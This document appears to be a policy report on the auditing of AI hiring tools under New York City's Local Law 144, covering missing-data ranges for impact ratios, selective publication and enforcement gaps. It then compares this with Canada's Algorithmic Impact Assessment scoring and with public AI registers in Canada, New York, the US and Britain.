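Many reports also lacked basic facts. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the tool was first used, which the law requires. They couldn't find the job position in 62%. They found a 2024 follow-up for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report, and without a version number it was hard to tell whether a change in a ratio reflected a change in the tool.

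Some companies drew strong conclusions anyway. One dashboard showed all of a tool's results in green, although the audit used only test data. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even to tools with no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it gave a failing verdict.

### How missing data widen the range

Most applicants can decline to state their sex or race, and many do. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several, the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the summary to state how many people had missing data but leaves them out of the impact ratios.

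Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x more applicants are of unknown group. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower end is the rate if none of the unknown applicants advanced, and the upper end is the rate if all of them did. Dividing each by the top group's rate, which is held fixed, gives the range for the impact ratio.

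For example, a group might have 100 known applicants, 40 of whom advanced. There are another 50 applicants whose group is unknown, and the highest selection rate of any group is 0.5.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None belong to the group (the published figure) | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All belong to it and none advanced | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
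| All belong to it and all advanced | 90/150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. A ratio above 1 means this group's rate is higher than the former top group's. If the true ratio were 1.2, the city's definition would give this group a ratio of 1 and the former top group a ratio of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

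This method gives a lower bound under 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits. That bound is a worst case that can't be true of every group at once, because the same 50 people can't all be Asian and all be white.

The researchers therefore also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example made up a fifth of known applicants, it would get 10 of the 50 unknown ones. Its range would shrink to between 40/110 and 50/110, or impact ratios of 0.73 to 0.91. Under this assumption, 28% of the lower bounds fall below 0.8.

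Both percentages measure how often missing data prevent a reader from ruling out a ratio below 0.8, not how many tools are biased. Gerchick and colleagues doubt the milder assumption because the literature suggests that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who state it. The choice of assumption matters most for the smallest groups. Under the worst-case assumption, a few unknown applicants can make almost any ratio possible for a small group, whereas the milder assumption assigns hardly any of those applicants to the group.

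Reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced would help a good deal. Suppose 20 of the 50 did. At worst, only the 30 who did not advance belong to the group, so its selection rate is 40/130 and its ratio is 0.62. At best, only the 20 who advanced belong to it, so the rate is 60/120 and the ratio is 1. The employer presumably already has this figure but is not legally required to publish it.

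### How 96% and 53% can both be right

According to Gerchick and colleagues, an earlier study by Wright and colleagues covered 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. This does not contradict the finding that 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8, because that figure counts audits rather than individual ratios.

| What is counted | Share below 0.8 | Study |
|---|---|---|
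| Individual impact ratios | About 4% | Wright and colleagues |
| Breakdowns with at least one low ratio | 23% | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Audits with at least one low ratio | 53% | Gerchick and colleagues |

A complete audit has 23 ratios. If each independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.96²³, or about 61%. If the auditor left out some small groups and reported only 18 ratios, the chance would be 52%. Real ratios aren't independent and the two samples differ, so the close match to 53% is partly luck, but the calculation shows that the 4% and 53% figures can both be true.

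Having at least one impact ratio below 0.8 is a poor criterion for banning a tool, because a small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In the rule's first sample audit, the screener selected seven of the 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if the tool gave these women the same chance of selection as the top group, 52.2%, a group of 17 would get a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

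Counting individual ratios can instead understate disparities. A tool that seriously disadvantaged one large group could still have 22 of its 23 ratios above 0.8, so it would barely affect a figure like 96%. Anyone setting a limit would need to consider each group's size and how far its ratio falls below 0.8.

### The ten recommendations

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws:

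1. Employers should submit audits to the enforcing agency, which should keep them all on one public webpage. Employers should also post them at a standard address on their own sites.
2. Employers should keep old audits online and give each new one a new address.
3. Audits should follow a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version, its date of first use and the period the data cover.
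4. Auditors should examine more characteristics, such as age, disability and pregnancy, and use standardised categories.
5. Auditors should get greater access to the systems, for example by running their own tests on a model without seeing its proprietary parameters.
6. Auditors should calculate results for applicants of unknown group and publish ranges like those above.
7. Auditors should explain how they combined data, and should measure gaps at the cut-offs employers really use.
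8. Clear published guidelines should determine what overall verdict an auditor can give.
9. Reports should disclose who reviewed the results and how the employer makes decisions about bias.
10. Employers should register a compliant audit before using a tool, and the agency should visibly penalise missing ones.

The first three look easy to carry out and would have saved the researchers most of their searching. The sixth and seventh would do more to improve the measurements. Gerchick and colleagues admit that many of the ten would be hard to carry out, partly because experts still disagree about how to audit algorithms. They also admit that all ten together would probably not be enough. None of the ten would set a numerical limit on the impact ratio.

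### Could the audits support a limit on hiring bias?

If the city council wanted to ban tools whose impact ratio fell below some threshold, it could use the audits to estimate roughly how many tools would fail at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Most audit summaries give the number of applicants, so an analyst could set aside ratios for very small groups. Many AI records lack such a measure of exposure. Gerchick and colleagues have published their data and code, which the council could use as a starting point.

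The results would still be hard to compare. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 and another with 0.85 might differ only because their auditors chose different comparators, time periods or pools of employers. There is also some evidence that a single threshold would not work well across employers. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a threshold for flagging individual decisions as biased and found that a value tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to another. It recommends recalibrating for each deployment. An impact ratio is a different measure, so this is only indirect evidence that a citywide limit would have a similar problem.

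Validity is a bigger problem. The impact ratio doesn't account for applicants' qualifications, so neither a low ratio nor a ratio of 1 proves whether a tool is fair. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that an audit of the model can't show who got a job, because interviews and human decisions come later. The 1978 federal guidelines partly address this by letting an employer defend a procedure that has an adverse impact if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The city's audits don't require evidence of either.

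An employer could also meet a limit on impact ratios by letting nearly everyone through the audited tool and making the real choice at a later stage. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Notice* (2026), from the payroll company ADP, reports an internal test of a résumé-rating tool on more than 48,000 résumés. The test is not an independent audit, and ADP doesn't think the city's law covers the tool when employers use it as intended, but the results follow the same format. Black men have the highest selection rate, at 84.9%, and white women the lowest, at 80.6%, which gives white women an impact ratio of 0.95. The gap looks larger in rejection rates, which are 19.4% for white women and 15.1% for Black men, or about 1.3 times as high. With a top selection rate of 84.9%, a group's impact ratio doesn't fall below 0.8 until its own selection rate drops below about 68%.

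The audits also can't determine what the threshold should be. The 0.8 mark predates the first audit by 45 years, and the choice between 0.8 and 0.9 depends on how much disparity people will accept to have a useful tool.

These data are therefore too weak to justify banning tools that fall below a fixed ratio. They could probably support a trigger for closer investigation, where some false alarms are acceptable. For example, the city could investigate any tool with a ratio below 0.8 at the employer's real cut-off, if the group had at least a few hundred applicants. It would need a separate trigger for audits with too much missing data, because employers could otherwise avoid investigation by not asking applicants about race. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems, running each one to check the company's data. The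 city could also use such a sample to find out how often its trigger was wrong, which it can't learn from the published summaries.

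## Which employers published audits and how the city checked them

The published audits also don't show how many are missing. An employer appears in the public record only if it decides that Local Law 144 covers its hiring software, gets an audit and posts the summary on its own website. Few employers had done so by the end of 2023, and for the law's first two years the city made little effort to find out whether the law required others to do the same.

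### Who decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers software that serves to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgment. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) limits that phrase to these situations:

- The employer relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking.
- The employer uses several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
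- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a human decision.

All of these describe how the employer hires, not the software. Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring tool. One counts the score for 50% of its decision, a recruiter's opinion for 30% and a writing test for 20%. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The other counts the score for 40% and the recruiter's opinion for 60%, so it doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrules the recruiter. An equal split between score and recruiter would also avoid the audit. Outsiders have no way to learn these weights, and many employers have probably never written them down.

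Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. SB 53 has less of this problem because it defines a frontier model by training compute, which doesn't depend on how much a customer relies on the model.

The condition was controversial before the law took effect. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making, in January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the phrase, and it stayed. Because it comes from the statute, DCWP presumably couldn't have deleted it, but could perhaps have defined it more broadly.

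The law also puts every duty on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors. DCWP states in its guidance that a vendor is not responsible for a bias audit of its own tool. The main reason is that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Putting the duties on employers makes coverage much harder to check, because the city would have to ask thousands of employers, whereas a few dozen vendors could probably list most of the employers that use these tools. Employers also don't have to send their audits to the city, so it has no list of who has complied.

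### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had published audits. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They recorded anything that looked relevant, and the researchers removed the false positives.

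They also looked for the notices that New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires. An employer must tell candidates at least 10 business days in advance that it will use such a tool.

| Employers searched | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
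| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may send them by email or mail and the students didn't submit applications. The students may also have missed some audits. They clicked through 19 pages on average when looking for one, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. The researchers learned of two more audits when they emailed the employers to check their results.

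The sample probably makes publication look more common than it was. It came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates and large internship providers, but the researchers added employers from their own pilot search, which had already found audits from 14 employers. The final 391 employers were drawn at random from a list of 511, so if all 14 were on the list, about 11 would have been drawn. Only about seven of the other 380 employers, or 2%, would then have published audits.

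### Why a missing audit proves little

An employer with no posted audit may be obeying the law, so Wright and colleagues reject reading the table as 95% non-compliance. They call the situation null compliance, meaning that each employer either complies or does not, but outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

They give seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The legal consequences in the table below follow from the law's ban on using a covered tool without a recent audit and a public summary.

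| Possible reason | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
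| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | No, provided it also posts the audit summary |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Depends on whether the posting is conspicuous enough |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs in order to comply. These replies may all be accurate, but the researchers had no power to check them.

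The search can't show how many of the 391 employers in the sample the law covered. If it covered only the 18 that posted audits, every covered employer published one. If it covered 100, the share was 18%, and if it covered all 391, it was 5%. Researchers can therefore report a compliance rate, meaning the share of employers seen to comply, but not a non-compliance rate. Even the 18 may not all be covered, since one employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

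The 100% end of this range is hard to believe. Wright and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that AI hiring software is widespread, though no reliable figure exists for how many employers use the kind the law covers. Groves and colleagues similarly reason that a city with thousands of employers should have produced more than the 19 audits they found in an early search. Five of those audits came from vendors with no duty to publish.

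Wright and colleagues would fix this by basing the audit requirement on the tool's purpose. Any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. That would end the argument about how much weight the result carries, but researchers would still not know which employers have such a tool. A short yearly declaration from every large employer, including those that use none, would provide that information.

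### Why employers with bad results may stay silent

The missing audits matter more because the employers that didn't publish them probably differ from those that did. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low impact ratio, but a rejected applicant or the EEOC could use a published one as evidence in a discrimination case. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish such results under a local law. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise a client that breaking the city's law is safer than complying.

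The penalties make this advice plausible. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, although the law doesn't make clear whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost much more, though one settlement they cite, between the EEOC and the tutoring company iTutorGroup, was for $365,000, which is less than that annual maximum. The incentive to withhold a bad audit depends more on the chance of getting caught, because an employer that expects the city never to ask has almost nothing to lose.

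There is some direct evidence that employers withhold audits. Drawing on interviews by Groves and colleagues, Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

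Selective publication can make bad results look rarer than they are. Suppose 200 employers each use a covered tool, and half of the tools have a bad result, meaning at least one impact ratio below 0.8. If 20% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 5% of those with bad results do, the public sees 20 good audits and 5 bad ones. The published share of bad results is then 20%, although the true share is 50%. A reader would see the same 25 audits if the true share were 20% and the results did not affect whether employers published.

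Trends in published results have the same problem. If only 2% of employers with bad results publish the following year, the published share of bad results falls from 20% to 9%, even though no tool has changed. A legislator could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the law was working.

Employers evidently don't withhold all unfavorable audits, since 53% of the 116 audits collected by Gerchick and colleagues had at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers may have been willing to publish these low ratios because they came from small groups. Auditors in the Groves interviews thought that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is not obviously different from the 53% in the published audits. The published audits probably still make hiring tools look fairer than they are, but nobody knows by how much, and the distortion could be modest.

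The individual ratios in the study by Wright and colleagues look even more favorable, though the study's figures are slightly inconsistent. It counts nine ratios below 0.8, or 2.3% of the total, but its headline figure implies about 4%. With 2.3% instead of 4%, the estimated chance that a complete audit contains a ratio below 0.8 falls from 61% to 42%. Auditors had also used the small-group exemption to leave out 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

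### What the auditors reported

Employers can also influence an audit before deciding whether to publish it. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but didn't think it was a very effective way to audit software.

Auditors had major difficulty getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty under the law to cooperate, so auditors had to persuade it to. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors sometimes blocked access. Some clients had no data on applicants' race or sex, and a few argued that this made bias impossible. One client without data on sex assumed that its applicants were half men and half women because the national population is.

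Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing records. One said that an auditor in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the interviewees said they would not do this. Another said that some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after the initial results showed a problem. If only bad first results get a second analysis, the final audits will on average look too favorable, even if no one is dishonest.

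The interviewees disagreed about how independent an auditor has to be. The law forbids auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the tool, but some also sold their clients advice on fixing the problems they found. Others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict. Two pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had carried out early audits in-house, reasoning that a different department counted as independent.

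Several interviewees did see benefits. One said that audits gave clients a single document describing their AI system, which helped ordinary staff take part in decisions about it. Wright and colleagues similarly think the law can best change the industry by making employers pause, measure their tools and ask whether they need them. These effects could help applicants, but they give legislators little to analyse. The auditors who reported benefits also sell these services.

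The interviews took place in the law's first six months, and not every auditor with published work agreed to take part. The interviews can show that these practices occurred, but not how common they were.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller judged the system "ineffective".

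DCWP examined 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff later examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the subjects of these potential violations as audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. When judging these companies, DCWP did not use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, although it could have done both.

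Some of the 17 potential violations may turn out to be lawful. One company could also account for several of them, so 17 out of 32 is not a violation rate. Still, two reviews of the same documents gave very different counts, which makes DCWP's finding of one problem weak evidence that the other audits were sound.

DCWP took the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had already published an audit. This is a more serious limitation of the sample, because checking these companies could reveal bad audits but not missing ones. The Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that the law might cover. DCWP did not routinely follow such leads.

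DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and that system worked badly. The Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's general help line, with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post and so a weaker source, reports that 3 of the 12 calls were routed correctly and that there were only two complaints in two years.

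Applicants would probably file few complaints even if the help line worked perfectly. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's page on the law, invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. To report one, an applicant has to know that software assessed the application, that the employer relied on the software's score enough for the law to apply, and that no audit exists. An employer that ignores the law altogether also sends no notice, so its applicants are the least likely to find out.

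Six months before the Comptroller's report, Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, told the city council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed.

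### What the city agreed to change

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is true in a narrow sense, since neither the city nor the state had measured how many covered employers had not published audits. But because DCWP checked only employers with published audits and received almost no complaints, it would probably have seen no such evidence even if most covered employers ignored the law.

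According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to:

- give clearer instructions for complaints and track each one from start to finish
- train staff across its divisions
- consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in investigations.

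It declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some of them. The accepted changes should improve the audits that employers already publish. The first two refusals matter more for coverage, because those measures could have helped find employers that had published nothing.

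Timko and Schmidt wrote their account for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under Local Law 144 and advertises them at the end of the article. DCI therefore benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. It also produced the HireVue audits with ratios above 1, and the lists from which DCWP drew its 32 companies may have included some of its work. DLA Piper, which advises employers on compliance, has a similar interest, but the two accounts agree on the main figures.

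### Enforcement by late 2026

DCWP has since become much more active, though mainly in other areas. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner around the start of 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the council in May that the agency had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history. He listed many recent cases, including $5 million from three delivery apps and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees, but none under Local Law 144.

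That list was a selection of successes, so it doesn't prove the agency has never issued a penalty under the law. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions before mid-2025 as rare, with no follow-up to make sure companies fixed the problems, and they mention no fines. As of late 2026, no penalty under Local Law 144 has been publicly confirmed.

The rules also appear unchanged, since DCWP still lists the version that took effect in July 2023. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. It uses Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool without amending it and sets no new duties for private employers.

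Lawyers still expect more scrutiny. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and reports that DCWP now has a research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

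It is unclear whether the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can proactively investigate employers that published no audit. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it was describing DCWP's consumer protection work. If that power extends to hiring tools, DCWP could ask a random sample of 300 large employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. If 30% turned out to be covered by the law, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, precise enough for a first real estimate of how many audits are missing.

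## Impact assessments and public registers of AI systems

Canada's federal government should find it easier than New York City does to collect mandated records, because it is checking its own departments. Since 2019, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, such as whether to approve a visa. The AIA goes further than most impact assessments because it converts a department's answers into a score that determines the department's duties. In that sense, Canada already has a working AI threshold, though the score comes from a questionnaire.

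### How Canada turns answers into duties

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum number of points for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, people served) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
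| Decision (the kind of decision) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (effects on rights, health, income and so on) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, security, quality) | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultations, audit trails and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise the risk score stays as it is. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of these levels:

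| Level | Score | Outside experts who must review it | Can it decide without direct human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | None | Yes |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | Yes |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | No |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | No |

Because the tool adds up points, a system can be very harmful in one respect and still get a middling score. A system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 31%, which is Level II. A real system like this would almost certainly get points for its data too, but even full marks for both impact and data come to only 63%, or Level III. To reach Level IV, a system also needs points for things like a complicated algorithm.

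Under the mitigation rule, a single point can determine whether a system may make decisions without a human. A system with 90 risk points (53%) and 61 mitigation points gets no deduction and stays at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its risk score drops to 76.5 points (45%), and the department can let it make decisions on its own. One extra safeguard listed on a form is a weak reason to remove the human. The four levels also divide the scale into equal quarters, which suggests that officials chose the boundaries by convention and not from data on where harm begins.

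### Two published assessments

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, published an assessment with 54 risk points and 38 mitigation points. The mitigation points earned a 15% deduction, which lowered the score from 54 to 46 after rounding and put the system at Level II. At that level, the department had to either consult an outside expert and publish the review or a summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

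The same answers would score differently today, because 38 of 77 mitigation points on the current scale is only 49%, too low for a deduction. The system would still be at Level II, with 54 of 169 points (32%), but a system nearer a boundary could change level. An earlier version of the Secretariat's tool had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so totals from different years are hard to compare. Departments publish many assessments in a machine-readable format, and an analyst could compare the answers to questions that appear in both versions, which New York's hiring audits don't allow.

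The other assessment covers employment insurance software that, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), looks for claims where recalculation would make no difference. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, with no deduction, which put it at Level I. The department therefore did not need a peer review, did not have to notify claimants and could let the software decide without direct human involvement. Officers still recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about the file, but a claimant who doesn't know that software was involved has less reason to ask.

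### Self-scoring and peer review

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. If they don't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but on risk questions it means a department can lower its risk score by knowing less about its system. Suppose a system should have 50 risk points (30%, Level II), but the department can't answer questions that account for 8 of them. Its score falls to 42 points, just under 25%, and it no longer needs a peer review.

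Peer review is the main protection against wrong answers on the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the questionnaire first and, if it needs correcting, to pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. But a system is reviewed only if its questionnaire score reaches Level II, so the departments that underestimate risk the most are the least likely to have an outsider correct them. Checking a random sample of Level I assessments would fix this at fairly low cost.

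The department also chooses the reviewer, although the guide recommends experts from outside the department and treats payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers assess the department's evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so the review is closer to indirect verification than to direct testing. The file they receive should include performance figures and bias test results. A rule-maker would most want to see these, but the department can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review.

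### How many assessments are missing

Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report from the directive's early days that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. The same report found that the Department of National Defence had failed to complete one. The total had reached 18 by about 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. It has probably risen since.

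In a 2023 answer to Parliament, *CIMM*, the immigration department reported a perfect score for complying with the directive and said it had published more assessments than any other department. The department may just be the most diligent at filing, so its high count doesn't show that it is the riskiest user of AI in government.

To calculate how many are missing, one needs to know how many systems the directive covers. Canada's first public AI register looked as if it might supply that number. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced it in November 2025, and Das and colleagues counted 409 systems in it. Dividing 18 by 409 gives 4%, but this is not a compliance rate, for several reasons:

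- The register came out more than a year after the count of 18.
- Departments use 86% of the listed systems internally, and many of these, such as tools for summarising documents, don't make or support decisions about people.
- About 44% of the systems were still in development, and departments have to publish an assessment only before launch.
- The directive generally exempted systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020.

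This is another case of null compliance, this time within a single government. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Scassa notes that the assessments are supposed to be on the government's open data portal "and some are". She suggests that the register link to them. If the register also recorded whether each system needed an assessment, anyone could count the missing ones.

Even that count would probably be too low. The OECD reports that officials compiled the register from existing sources, including the assessments themselves, answers to Parliament and freedom-of-information requests. A system that a department never assessed is therefore less likely to appear in it. The register includes only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Some of the others presumably use no AI, but the register doesn't show which ones.

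### What the register records

Das and colleagues studied how departments describe their AI systems, not how well the systems work. About a quarter of the entries (24.4%) don't specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the outputs or recognise mistakes. Some entries describe the system as a pilot, but others present it as reliable or don't mention uncertainty, even for tasks that software often gets wrong, such as checking identity documents.

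Each entry has a field for results, but departments mostly use it to describe intended benefits such as "reducing workload". The fields that Das and colleagues list include neither an error rate nor a measure of exposure, such as the number of decisions the system has made.

The register's stated purposes are to inform Canadians, help departments plan and reduce duplication, and it may well achieve them. It is an early version. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records a public consultation on improvements between January and March 2026, with a report due in the autumn.

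### New York's list of its own tools

New York City has published a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use for longer than Canada has had a register. The 2025 list, in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35* (2026), contains 86 tools, including 17 reported by the health department and 3 by the police department.

The number of agencies reporting tools rose from 11 in 2022 to 14, fell to 13 in 2024, and then rose to 19. AI use in the city seems unlikely to have shrunk in 2024, so the dip probably reflects a change in reporting. Better reporting could also explain part of the rise to 19, and the list alone doesn't show how much came from wider use.

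The State Comptroller, whose office also reviewed enforcement of New York City's hiring law, criticised the city's oversight of its own AI in 2023 and published a follow-up in August 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory, that it relies on agencies to report their own tools, and that risk assessments are voluntary or consultative. The city replied that its latest list documented a record number of tools, but that list could still leave out much of what agencies use.

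Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had only partly carried out each of the Comptroller's three recommendations from 2023. It had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. Those requirements and procedures matter more for setting safety thresholds than the number of tools the city lists. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate the tools' risks and take complaints from the public. It was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond six budgeted positions.

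### Inventories in the United States and Britain

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found that 15 of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, but as in New York, some of that growth may be due to better reporting.

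A White House memorandum of April 2025 added duties for "high-impact" uses, meaning those where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, write an impact assessment and monitor the results. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these duties with a written justification, but the agency must report the waiver and publish a summary. Published waivers can be useful evidence because they explain why a record is missing. However, agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and they don't need a waiver for a system they wrongly leave out.

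Britain requests better data than Canada, but its records cover fewer systems. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a department fills in a public form for each tool. The form includes questions about how well the model performs and how often officials use it, two of the things missing from Canada's register. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, yet a parliamentary committee found only 33 published records in January 2025.

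### Forecasts and measurements

An impact assessment is mostly a forecast, because officials complete it before anyone has used the system. For example, the employment insurance software's 30 risk points reflect what officials expected and how the project was set up, but they don't indicate how often the software is wrong.

The error rate would not be hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software marks 100,000 claims as needing no recalculation. Officers could pick 1,000 of these at random and recalculate them anyway. If the amount changed in 20 cases, the error rate would be about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.9 percentage points. About 2,000 people (probably between 1,100 and 2,900) would then be getting the wrong amount. A legislator could use that result, which the questionnaire answers cannot provide, to set a maximum error rate.

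Comparing forecasts with results in this way would also make the forecasts more useful. Over time, officials could learn whether Level III systems do more harm than Level II systems, and could move the boundaries if they don't. Canada comes closer to this than the other regimes here. Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, monitor the system's outcomes, and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes significantly. But each department sets its own schedule and updates the assessment by answering the same questions again, none of which cover whether the earlier answers turned out to be right.

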